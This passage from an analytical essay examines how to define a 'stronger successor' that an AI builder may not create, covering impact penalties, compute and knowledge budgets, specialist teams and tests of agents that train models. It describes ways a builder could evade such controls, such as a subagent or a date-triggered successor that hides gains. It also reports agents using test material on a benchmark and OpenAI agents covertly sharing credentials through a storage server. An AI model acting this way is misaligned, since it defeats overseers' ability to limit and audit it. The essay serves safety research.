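Armstrong replies that the second robot need not be anything we would call an agent. It might be a machine that rolls forward without making decisions, or even a boulder the builder has pushed down the corridor. If a boulder rolls past the red button, it makes no sense to ask what would happen if it "decided" to go south, because its momentum determines its path. But a robot's program determines its path just as firmly, so we need some reason to say that the robot could have turned and the boulder couldn't. We can't add up the power of every agent the builder creates until we can tell which things are agents. In *Stuart_Armstrong comments on Stepwise inaction and non-indexical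 impact measures*, Armstrong calls this a very tricky unsolved problem and suspects that it has no solution.

The rule against stronger successors avoids part of the difficulty, because it identifies successors by their history, whether or not they are agents. But we still have to decide what a successor could have done before we can work out its attainable utility. If we hold its program and inputs fixed, any deterministic machine, even a superhuman planner, has only one reachable outcome. If we allow any program its hardware can run, an empty computer is as strong as one running the best software anyone could install on it. The useful option between these is to keep the system's knowledge and skills, change only its goal, and ask how well it would achieve the new one. This works for a system that accepts goals as instructions, but if a machine's goal is mixed up with everything else in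 its code, the line between skill and goal is partly a matter of choice.

### Turner's revised penalty

In 2020 Turner proposed a different repair, which does not involve identifying agents. The earlier penalty measures an agent's ability to pursue auxiliary rewards, but an agent usually seeks power to pursue its own goal, R. A clever enough agent can therefore find a plan that makes it much better able to pursue R without changing its measured ability to pursue the auxiliary rewards. Turner suggested dropping the auxiliary rewards and penalizing the agent for becoming better able to pursue R.

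Write V_R(s) for the agent's attainable utility for R in state s, and let

gain = expected V_R in the state after action a − expected V_R in the state after doing nothing

The revised penalty is

λ × max(gain, 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅))

The penalty leaves out the reward the agent earns at the current step, so the agent isn't penalized for doing its job well. It also ignores losses, since an agent that works modestly may well lose some ability to maximize R. The denominator is how much the agent loses by doing nothing for one step. Turner chose it because a very capable agent's attainable utility hardly changes in absolute terms. Even locking such an agent in a box might barely reduce what it could eventually achieve.

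This answers the version of Armstrong's argument that relies on the gap between R and the auxiliary rewards. In the grid world, the builder's attainable utility for the main reward includes blue buttons that the second robot presses, because the builder can always wait. A successor that will produce a lot of R therefore counts as a gain for the builder, even if it takes no orders. To hide this gain, the successor would have to keep R low, although R is what the builder wants. The revised penalty also did better in the off-switch test. A learning agent with the simple form of the earlier penalty disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less, while an agent with the revised penalty disabled it only when λ was 0.125 or less.

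The baseline remains a problem. Once a successor is running, the builder can do nothing forever and incur no penalty. It can also avoid the penalty during construction by making the successor's program depend on the date. If the builder finishes in five turns, the successor waits one turn and then maximizes R. If the builder pauses for a turn and finishes in six, the successor starts at once. Maximization starts at the same time either way, so the measured gain from continuing to build, rather than doing nothing, is zero at each step. Armstrong sent Turner this example, and Turner agreed that it worked against the revised penalty but doubted that it ruled out the whole approach. In the 2021 AXRP interview, Turner still thought some measure based on the main goal might make sense, but he leaned toward thinking that there was no clean way to stop a utility maximizer from wanting power.

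### Measuring the successor directly

The penalties above use measurements of the builder to estimate how much power it has created. We could instead estimate V_R separately for the successor and the builder, as in the table of chess players and intruders, and forbid the successor if its average is higher than the builder's. Armstrong's second robot could not evade this test just by refusing orders.

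But the builder's attainable utility takes into account everything it could do, including building successors. If it can build X in k turns and direct X at the reward R, then

V_R(A) ≥ γᵏ × V_R(X)

With γ = 0.99 and k = 10, the builder's attainable utility is at least 90% of its successor's, even if the builder can't do any of the work itself. If delay doesn't reduce utility, no successor that the builder can direct counts as stronger, so the rule forbids none of them. We therefore have to calculate the builder's attainable utility as if it could not build anything. It can still use its existing tools, but any new script that makes the builder better at something may then count as stronger than the builder, much as under the any-domain rule.

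The copy that lacks its mild builder's mildness also passes, because attainable utility leaves out how hard a system tries. We could instead measure what each system achieves when it makes decisions as it normally does. The copy would then usually score higher, but a successor that normally holds back would look weaker than it is.

None of these quantities is easy to obtain. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list the need to compute optimal values for every auxiliary reward among AUP's main limitations. These values can be computed in a grid world but not for a reward such as "gather money" in a real economy. In practice, testers would give each system a set of goals in a simulated environment and record how far it got. The results would form another capability profile, with goals in place of domains, and each result would be only a lower bound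 on what the system could achieve.

The results also depend on the tools and access a system has. Without a network connection, the intruder can't steal anything, so its attainable utility for gathering money is close to zero. With a connection, it might be 0.9. The builder's is 0.4, so which system counts as stronger depends on the connection. Giving both systems the same tools and access makes the comparison fair, but may not match how people will use them. If the successor is going to run a company's payment system and the builder never had access to one, testers should score the successor with that access.

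What a system can bring about also depends on the rest of its environment. Its ability to stay on depends on how closely people watch it, and its ability to make money depends on what its competitors can do. A successor that ranks below its builder today can therefore rank above it next month, with no change to its code, if someone gives it a password, a bank account or a thousand more processors.

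## Limiting the resources a successor may use

Since extra processors can make a system stronger without any change to its code, the rule could limit the processors and leave strength undefined. People would set a fixed budget, and the builder could not create a successor that exceeds it. The obvious candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a system, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). The budget could also cover the compute, memory and time a successor takes to run, and the data it learns from. (Another option is to limit how much the successor can output, which is closely related to quantilizing.) Write rⱼ(X) for the amount of resource j that successor X uses and bⱼ for the budget. The rule forbids X if

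rⱼ(X) > bⱼ for at least one resource j

### Counting before building

Testers can measure a successor's capability only once it exists, and by then the builder may already have broken the rule. Anyone can work out training compute in advance. For a language model, the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspector can check this against the hardware: a thousand chips that each average 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 35 days.

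Resources can also be added. Ten systems that each took 10²⁴ FLOP to train took 10²⁵ altogether, whereas adding the scores of ten systems doesn't give their combined capability. One budget can therefore cover everything the builder makes, including whatever its successors make. The budget must be shared, because if every successor got a fresh one, a line of k successors could use k times as much. Time and data need more care. Two systems that run in parallel for a day finish in one day, so a time budget should count machine-hours. Two systems that study the same textbook together haven't learned twice as much as one.

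A budget also allows ordinary software that the any-domain rule would forbid. Under that rule, the builder may not write a script that renames files better than the builder can, but such a script fits within a budget because it uses no training compute and hardly any memory.

### A stronger system on half the compute

A successor can stay within a resource limit and still be stronger than its builder, because systems can differ greatly in what they get from the same resources. Suppose the builder, A, took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and each successor has the same budget. Suppose also that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months. Two years after A's training, the same performance takes an eighth of the compute. A then trains B with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the budget, which is equivalent to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the old efficiency. If every fourfold increase in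 effective compute adds 10 points in each domain (an invented figure) and A scores 60 everywhere, then B scores 70 everywhere and dominates A despite using half the compute.

Here are invented costs for all four of the example successors.

| Successor | How the builder makes it | FLOP the builder spends | FLOP including reused models |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (70, 70, 70, 70) | trains it with newer algorithms | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
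| C (99, 20, 20, 20) | trains a small specialist | 10²² | 10²² |
| D (95, 95, 95, 55) | fine-tunes a model that a company released | 10²³ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| E (50, 50, 50, 50) | trains it with wasteful algorithms | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |

If the rule counts only what the builder spends, it forbids E, the only successor weaker than the builder in every domain, and permits the other three.

D is included once reused models are counted. The same accounting has to cover distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a large one. Training the small model may take little compute, but much of its ability comes from the compute used to train the large one. Aguirre, who proposes compute caps for AI companies, would count the large model's training in both cases.

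No way of counting compute would make the limit cover C, because narrow systems need so little of it. Aguirre points out that some of the most capable AI systems, such as those that play games or make scientific predictions, are narrow and need far less compute than the caps would allow. Aguirre regards this as an advantage, since the caps wouldn't restrict useful tools. A similar limit on successors would permit a chess specialist, but it would also permit a specialist in breaking into computers.

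A training budget also does not account for what a system gains by computing for longer when it runs. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities recently began improving faster at about the time developers started using more compute at run time and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Progress on one programming benchmark, WeirdML V2, did not speed up. Epoch suggests this may be because the benchmark gives models only five attempts and no external tools. If that is right, restricting the resources a successor may use at run time can hold back its performance even when its training was excellent.

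Which of two systems is stronger may depend on the running budget. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, compares AI agents with people using an "expenditure horizon", the amount of spending at which human effort and AI effort achieve the same progress. Similarly, a builder could be ahead of its successor with one budget and behind with another, so that one does better with ten dollars to spend on a task and the other with ten thousand. The rule needs to limit total operations as well as operations per second, since a slow system can do as much computation as a fast one if it runs for longer. It also has to stop compute from being shifted between the running and training budgets. Otherwise, a successor could spend its running budget on writing practice problems and worked solutions, then train the next system on them.

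### How fast a budget goes out of date

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of the halving time: six months, seven and a half months, and the eight months used in the example. At eight months, a budget would have to shrink to 1/64 of its size over four years just to keep a successor's performance constant.

These estimates may overstate what a builder can gain with fixed compute, because some algorithms improve efficiency only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with hypothetical numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so efficiency seems to have improved by a factor of 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3. But suppose that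 if the company had run the new algorithms on only 10²⁵ FLOP, the old ones would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result. Efficiency at that scale would then have improved by a factor of only 2.5, which is the gain available to a builder that can't increase its compute.

Measurements on small models fit this. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with each year's public methods and each year's public data from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that scale, better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and better model designs improved it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency improved about 44-fold in six years, so the compute needed for the same performance halved roughly every 13 months. Small scale may not be the whole explanation, since companies also have unpublished methods. A data budget that limits only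 quantity would still allow better data, and data quality seems to have mattered more than model design.

A defender of resource limits can set the budget low and leave a wide margin. If the limit is 10²¹ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the builder's own training compute, efficiency has to improve 10,000-fold before a successor trained from scratch can match the builder. The compute needed would have to halve 13.3 times, which takes nearly nine years at eight months per halving. This is the strongest case for a resource rule, and the limit still permits ordinary scripts. But it depends on the halving time staying about the same, and a builder that reuses existing models doesn't have to wait for these efficiency gains.

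Recent data from OpenAI suggest that the pace of progress can change abruptly. In *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, and its *loss* measures how badly it does so. Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. All 13 models were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

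Loss can fall because a company uses more compute or because it uses compute better, and a budget prevents only the first. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. With steady growth, standard scaling laws predict that loss will fall by gradually smaller amounts each year, so either OpenAI's compute grew unusually fast or it began to get more from each operation. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that both happened. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This explanation is plausible and doesn't require research itself to have become seven times faster. But if improvements can accumulate and arrive together, a budget that shrinks on a smooth schedule may be far too large for a year or more.

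The curve may also exaggerate the change. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a worry that the curve's shape is partly an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. It also notes that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens partway through the series. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that two capability indices, one of them Epoch's, show no matching break. To explain the mismatch, METR researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

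Capability has also risen while pretraining loss stayed about the same. Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively.

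Pachocki suggests loss itself as a shared safety metric. A successor rule could stop a training run when its loss reaches the builder's. Unlike a compute budget, this limit would automatically account for better algorithms and data, although nobody knows the final loss before the run begins. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Lorica reports that Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, also points out that a limit on pretraining would give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning. A builder under a loss limit could do the same, so the rule would also need a separate budget for later training.

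### Compute limits for people

Existing proposals and laws set rules for companies based on compute. Aguirre would prohibit any model whose training takes more than 10²⁷ FLOP or that runs at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, unless an international agreement lifts the caps. Companies operating in the United States would have to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Both law and hardware would enforce the caps. Large clusters of AI chips would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. Aguirre considers this feasible because only a few companies make such chips. An international agency could lower the caps as algorithms improve.

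The running cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second is loose enough to allow a very large number of copies of a 100-billion-parameter language model to run at once. Such a model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so the copies could together produce around 500 million tokens a second before reaching the cap.

The European Union's AI Act, as published in July 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This total includes the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. The developer of such a model has extra duties, such as assessing it for systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent. The 2024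 text also provides for the Commission to change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model, with duties of its own, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the cutoff is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the company can't find out how much compute the original model took, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead.

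The EU amended the Act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The rules for general-purpose models already apply. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

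These thresholds can be quite inaccurate and still work because people can correct the errors. If a harmless model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, its developer does some extra paperwork, and if a dangerous one falls below that, the Commission can designate it anyway. A builder that uses the number as its whole definition of "stronger" has no similar way to correct errors.

### When the builder is an AI

Some ways of counting compute also fail when an AI builds the successor. Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed a system's output, including the training of any AI that contributed to it, and stops only where a human has significantly changed the input. Anything A designs depends on A's own training, so under this rule every neural network it makes starts with a count of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the budget is also 10²⁵ FLOP, even the smallest network exceeds it.

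If we count only the resources used after the builder's own training, a copy of the builder uses none, and a copy without the mildness uses only what it takes to remove the mildness, perhaps a short round of fine-tuning. The Commission's one-third threshold wouldn't help, because such a change might take a tiny fraction of the original compute. And unless the rule added up successive changes, ten modifications that each used 30% of the original compute would use three times that compute in total without any of them creating a new model.

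A memory budget is better at ruling out copies. If the builder has 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, it occupies 200 gigabytes. Under a 20-gigabyte limit, it can't run a complete copy of itself, whether mild or not, and it can't edit itself and keep running at full size. It could still distil itself into a smaller model. The limit must also count any model the successor uses over a network. Otherwise, a tiny program could send its hard questions to a large model.

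Under Aguirre's accounting, if a company trains several models and people discard most of them, the discarded models don't count towards the total for the one that remains. Aguirre's wording requires human judgment, so the exemption wouldn't apply if an AI builder chose which models to discard. A successor rule should keep that restriction, because otherwise an AI builder could train a thousand small systems and keep the best without counting the rest.

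Finally, the builder may improve the algorithms itself. METR's *Notes* lists an April 2026 study that classified human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. So AI agents already contribute to the kind of progress that makes budgets outdated. Regulators of companies can at least follow published research and lower the limits as algorithms improve. But a builder that found a tenfold improvement on its own could use it before anyone else knew about it. To prevent this, the people who set the budget would have to see the builder's methods as well as its electricity use.

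### Metering knowledge

A compute budget does not distinguish a theorem prover from a program for breaking into computers if both took the same amount of training. One difference between them is the knowledge they contain. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed limiting the information a system receives as well as its computing resources, a technique Drexler calls "knowledge metering".

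The process starts with an AI that can already improve AI systems. People ask it for the smallest system that can still pass a wide range of tests after suitable lessons, rather than for a smarter one. Size is measured by minimum description length (MDL), the length of the shortest adequate description of the system. Vocabulary and most facts take up a lot of space and are easy to teach later, so compression removes them and leaves a compact learner that knows very little. (This differs from the distillation described earlier, in which a small model imitates a large one.) People then make several copies and teach each one a specialty from material they have checked. They can compress the trained specialists again to remove anything the specialty doesn't need, including the ability to keep learning. In use, a specialist starts every task from the same saved state and keeps nothing from the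 last one.

This approach is attractive because some knowledge is impossible to work out. In Drexler's example, a system with no information about human languages can't guess whether a dictionary should be in Chinese, English or Klingon. Similarly, a system can't work out from pure mathematics which software a particular bank uses. Better algorithms let a system do more with the same compute, but they can't supply a historical fact that nothing in its input implies. The approach therefore offers some protection against a specialist like C, which needs so little compute that a compute budget wouldn't stop it.

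Drexler admits that it may be "extraordinarily hard to judge" how much a system could infer from samples of everyday knowledge. Tasks can also carry information about the outside world, so each one begins from a saved state. Drexler also warns that people could combine safe specialists into a risky system, and that designing a circuit and planning a strategy lie on one continuum of reasoning from ends to means.

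Counting the knowledge in bits wouldn't help much, since a password takes up less space than a recipe but can be more dangerous. The danger depends on which facts the successor has, so someone must decide which kinds of knowledge are dangerous. This is much like choosing a list of dangerous domains, except that the choice comes before training instead of after testing. Drexler's plan also assumes that people can start the process while the AI is not yet working against them. Under a successor rule, the builder writes the successor's code and prepares its lessons, and it could put knowledge into either. People would have to check both, or prepare the lessons themselves and keep the code too short to hide much knowledge.

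## Successors that learn, combine or resist measurement

The definitions so far compare a builder with a successor as if each had one fixed set of scores. But a successor can keep learning after the builder has finished it, it can work with other successors, and its score can change if testers allow it more attempts. A definition of "stronger" therefore has to specify which systems to compare, when to compare them and which test to use. If it includes a resource budget, it also has to specify whose resources count and for how long.

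### A weak system that keeps learning

E, which scores 50 in every domain, is weaker than the builder, and every rule based on scores permits it. If E learns from its work and gains a point a week in each domain, it will match the builder after ten weeks and B after twenty.

If the rule judges successors only at creation, E passes permanently, and so does nearly any other system that learns, because a neural network does no better than chance before training. Counting training as part of creation helps, but the builder could still release a half-trained system and let its users finish the training.

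Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, measured how much a short period of training can add. They gave AI agents a base model, a language model that has had only pretraining and is not yet a useful assistant. Each agent had ten hours on one graphics processor to raise the model's score on one test. On a test of function calling, or writing correct commands for other software, four base models averaged 1.5%. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised the score of one of them, Google's Gemma-3-4B, to 89%.

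Some of the ability that training appears to add is already in the base model, which often gets an answer right but writes it in the wrong format. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt and dropped the chat format, the base models' average score across all seven tests in the benchmark rose from 7.5% to 18.1% without any training. A test given when a system is created can therefore underrate it, even if the system never changes.

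Judging E by its expected peak would catch it, if someone could estimate that peak. The forecast needs a limit on time, data and compute, because without one almost any learner might eventually match the best program its hardware can run. Even with a limit, the peak depends on who does the training. An agent that used a model from September 2025 raised the base models' average PostTrainBench score only to 9.9%. By August 2026 the figure was 44.7%, according to Clark in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 468*. The base models were no better, but the agents training them had improved, so an estimate of the base models' peak based on what agents could do in 2025 would have been much too low.

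Testers can also train a system themselves and see how capable it becomes. Clark reports that the startup Thinking Machines did something similar before releasing the weights of its model Inkling. It fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests, tested them on dangerous tasks, including cyberattacks, and found them comparable to existing open models. Such a test gives only a lower bound on the peak, since someone else may train the model longer or with better methods.

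Continuous testing doesn't need a forecast. If testers check E every four weeks, it can be only about four points over the limit before they notice. A model that can gain 80 points in ten hours could be much further over. Continuous testing also makes the rule more than a ban on building. When E overtakes the builder in week eleven, the builder isn't building anything, so the rule has to specify who must stop E, and someone has to make sure that they still can. (The builder may be learning too. As with chains of successors, the comparison should use its original scores.)

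A simpler option is to freeze E, so that it neither updates itself nor keeps notes between tasks. A test at creation is then adequate, except that better prompts and tools might later make E more capable. However, E stops getting better at the job the builder made it for.

### Four specialists and a router

Suppose the builder makes four specialists like C, each of which scores 99 in a different domain and 20 in the other three. Each averages 39.75, far below the builder's 60. But if every task goes to the right specialist, the group scores 99 in every domain.

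The choice of specialist doesn't have to be very good. If a router (a small program that passes tasks along) sends a fraction p of the tasks in each domain to a wrong specialist, the group's score there is

99(1 − p) + 20p = 99 − 79p

This is above 60 whenever p is below 39/79, or about 49%. A router that chose at random would be wrong three times in four and score 39.75, the same as a single specialist's average.

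The every-domain rule and the average both permit each specialist separately. A compute budget permits all four even when their compute is added together, because specialists like C take so little compute to train. The any-domain rule forbids all four. A rule that counts a system's tools as part of it would forbid the router, but the builder could drop the router and let people choose a specialist for each task. To close this gap, the rule has to treat everything the builder has running as a single team. In the table, the team's score in each domain is the best score of any member.

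| Specialists running | Team profile | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (99, 20, 20, 20) | 39.75 |
| 2 | (99, 99, 20, 20) | 59.5 |
| 3 | (99, 99, 99, 20) | 79.25 |
| 4 | (99, 99, 99, 99) | 99 |

A rule based on the average would permit two specialists and forbid the third, although the third is no stronger than the others. The every-domain rule would permit three.

It is harder to decide whether the team includes the builder. If it does, the builder's team with a successor X scores at least as high as the builder in every domain, and higher exactly where X beats the builder. The team therefore dominates the builder if X is ahead in even one domain, and the every-domain rule becomes the any-domain rule. The same happens with any index that rises whenever a domain score rises. A defender of the more lenient rules can say that a builder with a chess engine is hardly a new danger, and that the builder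 should count as a team only with systems that add something dangerous. That seems reasonable, but it requires a list of dangerous domains, which those rules were meant to avoid.

Testers of commercial models already face this choice. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which refuses some questions. When an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those questions instead, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top, and the combination came first on Artificial Analysis's main index with a score of 64.9. When testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately, Fable 5's standing dropped significantly.

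### Copies and speed

A thousand copies of the builder all have the builder's profile, but together they may do better. Suppose each copy solves a task with probability s, the copies fail independently, and someone can recognize a correct answer. The chance that at least one of k copies succeeds is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Five copies together succeed 99% of the time when s = 0.6, and seven copies do when s = 0.5, so a small group of E's could beat a single builder.

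Agents can also share what they find out. In an incident that Clark describes, AI agents at OpenAI discovered that they could write files into Artifactory, a program the company used to store software. They used it as a message board to exchange credentials, techniques and progress reports, and eventually gained the ability to run their own code there. Testing one agent alone would have given little idea of what the group could do.

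Speed does not affect a system's score on an untimed test. Under a time limit, higher speed has the same effect as extra time, and some systems gain more from this than others. In PostTrainBench, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while one using GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten hours. Doubling the speed would probably have helped the Claude agent less than the GPT agent.

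### Agents that train other models

A builder needs the skill to create a successor, and recent agents have some of it. Rank and colleagues cite the Darwin-Gödel Machine, a 2025 system, as an example of coding agents that improve themselves. PostTrainBench tests a different skill, improving another model.

The benchmark pairs four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters with seven tests that cover mathematics, science, coding, function calling, writing and health advice. The agent gets internet access but no starter code or training data, and chooses its own methods. It may not train on the test questions, alter the test or swap in another model. A language model checks for cheating, and any run it flags receives the base model's original score. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to tests where ordinary post-training raises scores less.

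For comparison, the versions that the models' own developers trained as assistants average 51.1%. The best agent in the March 2026 paper, which used Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%, and the conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports a best result of 27.9%. Claude Opus 5 achieved the 44.7% that Clark reports while running inside Locus, research software from the startup Intology. That score covers 85% of the distance from the untrained models to the developers' versions. On a variant of the benchmark that allowed more than 4,000 processor-hours, Locus reached 51.6% and beat the official assistant version of one base model, Qwen3-1.7B.

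The agents did best on single skills, even early on. Gemma-3-4B scored 89% on function calling after an agent trained it, compared with 67% for Google's own assistant version, and another small model reached 91%, compared with 84% for its developer's version. But the agents trained each model for one test, so the resulting models, much like C, were less general than the developers' versions, which were trained for broad ability. Each cost up to about $30 in processor time, plus the cost of running the agent. This is worrying for a rule that permits specialists, because a builder could easily afford four of them and a router.

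*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that trained a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, over several weeks with no human involvement. It scored 0.86 in a public contest where the best human entry scored 0.87, and ranked eighth of about 4,000.

None of these results shows an agent building something stronger than itself. The models in PostTrainBench are far smaller than the ones that trained them. The agents also relied mostly on the standard method of training a model on examples of good answers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent one from human researchers, which the agents had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved at most 15% of the human method's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of processor time. So today's agents can make a weak system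 much better with known methods, which makes a successor like E a practical concern, but they are much less able to invent new methods.

### The software around a model

The same results show how much an agent's skill depends on the software that runs its model, gives it tools and manages its memory.

| Model | Surrounding software | PostTrainBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | OpenCode | 7.7% |
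| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Codex CLI | 19.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenCode | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 17.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Code | 31.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | TrainExplorer | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 36.2% |

With OpenCode, GPT-5.1 Codex Max barely improved on the 7.5% that the untrained models score, whereas the choice of software hardly mattered for Claude Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 ranked behind GPT-5.6 Sol with one set of software and ahead of it with another.

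*TrainExplorer (2026)*, the source of the last three results, describes how its software produced the gain. One agent reads a library of more than 300 papers and lists possible training strategies. Three others then propose an experiment, run it and analyse the result, changing only one part of the training process each time to isolate its effect. With one of the base models, the full system scored 37.8%, compared with 32.5% without the planning and 34.2% without the one-change rule.

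A builder that writes better software for itself has made a successor without using any training compute, and comparing the bare models would show no change. Training can also give the model itself the skill that the software supplied. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo (2026)* distinguishes systems like TrainExplorer from its own approach, which generates practice tasks and records of agents' work on them so that a model can learn to do post-training itself. When scoring a successor, testers should therefore use the best software that anyone is likely to give it.

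### Best performance and reliable performance

Testers have to decide how many attempts to allow, even when measuring one system on one day. Suppose the builder always succeeds at 60% of the tasks in a domain and always fails at the rest. E's score of 50 could mean that it always succeeds at half the tasks, or that it succeeds half the time at every task.

| System | One attempt | At least one success in four | Four successes in four |
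|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| E, always succeeds at half the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| E, succeeds half the time at every task | 50% | 94% | 6% |

The two versions of E have the same ordinary score, but with four attempts the erratic one does far better than the builder. Changing the number of attempts can therefore change the order of the systems, unlike stretching a scale.

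Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this difference in 18 AI models. Their test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four similar versions, and each model answered every question six times. If it was right c times out of six, its scores for that question are

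- one attempt: c/6
- at least one success in four: 1 − C(6 − c, 4)/C(6, 4)
- four successes in four: C(c, 4)/C(6, 4)

where C(m, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from m. A model that is right five times out of six scores 83%, 100% and 33%.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. They averaged 85.8% on the strictest score, which requires four correct answers to each of the four versions in a family, or 16 in all. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single attempt and by 29.4 on the strictest score, because small error rates compound.

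Which of two models ranks higher can depend on how success is scored, though the evidence for this is weak. GPT-6.2 Sol beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 98.4% to 97.9% when one success in four attempts was enough, but lost by 95.8% to 97.5% when all four had to succeed. Both differences are within the margin of error. How much a model reasons before answering seems to matter more. On the strictest score, GPT-6.2 Astra led the older GPT-6 Astra by 92.4% to 83.4% at the highest effort setting. At low effort, the newer model's score fell by at least 18 points and the older model's by only 2.5, which put the newer model about seven points behind. The margins of error are several points on each score, but a test at one effort setting could easily rank a successor below its builder when a test at another would rank it above.

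The results also show that extra attempts, and therefore extra copies, help less than they would if failures were independent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right 68.7% of the time. If its failures were independent and every question equally hard, it would be right at least once in four attempts 99% of the time. It actually managed this 83.6% of the time, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same questions.

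The score a rule should use depends on the danger. Best performance matters for breaking into a computer, because an attacker may be able to try a thousand times and needs only one success. Reliability matters more for a long plan that fails if any step fails, or an attack that a single mistake would expose. A cautious rule would forbid a successor that beats the builder on either score, but it would require more testing and forbid many systems that are merely erratic.

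Any of these scores can also stop measuring what people want to know. Shi and colleagues report that their training system detected that its internal test no longer tracked outside performance in its weakest domain. In PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and was also caught using test material most often, with 12 flags in 84 runs. Under a successor rule, inflating the builder's score is worse than inflating the successor's, because it raises the limit for everything the builder makes, while an inflated successor score only makes the rule stricter.

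### What a builder can know about its creation

Testing would matter less if a builder could tell how strong a successor is from its code. In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) proves that, on one measure of intelligence, an idealized artificial general intelligence (AGI) always ranks above any AGI that it creates alone and fully understands.

The measure uses programs that print other programs. Alexander defines a set of programs called Intuitive Ordinal Notations, or "notations" for short. A program is a notation if and only if everything it prints is also a notation, and the set is the smallest one that fits this description. Each notation has a rank, which is the smallest ordinal greater than the ranks of everything it prints. (Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1.)

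- A program that stops without printing anything has rank 0.
- A program that prints that program has rank 1.
- A program that goes on forever, printing notations of rank 0, 1, 2 and so on, has rank ω.
- A program that prints the rank-ω program has rank ω + 1.

The level of an AGI X, written |X|, is the smallest ordinal greater than the rank of every notation that X knows to be a notation. X counts as knowing a fact if it would eventually state that fact when told to keep listing everything it knows forever. X is truthful if everything it knows is true.

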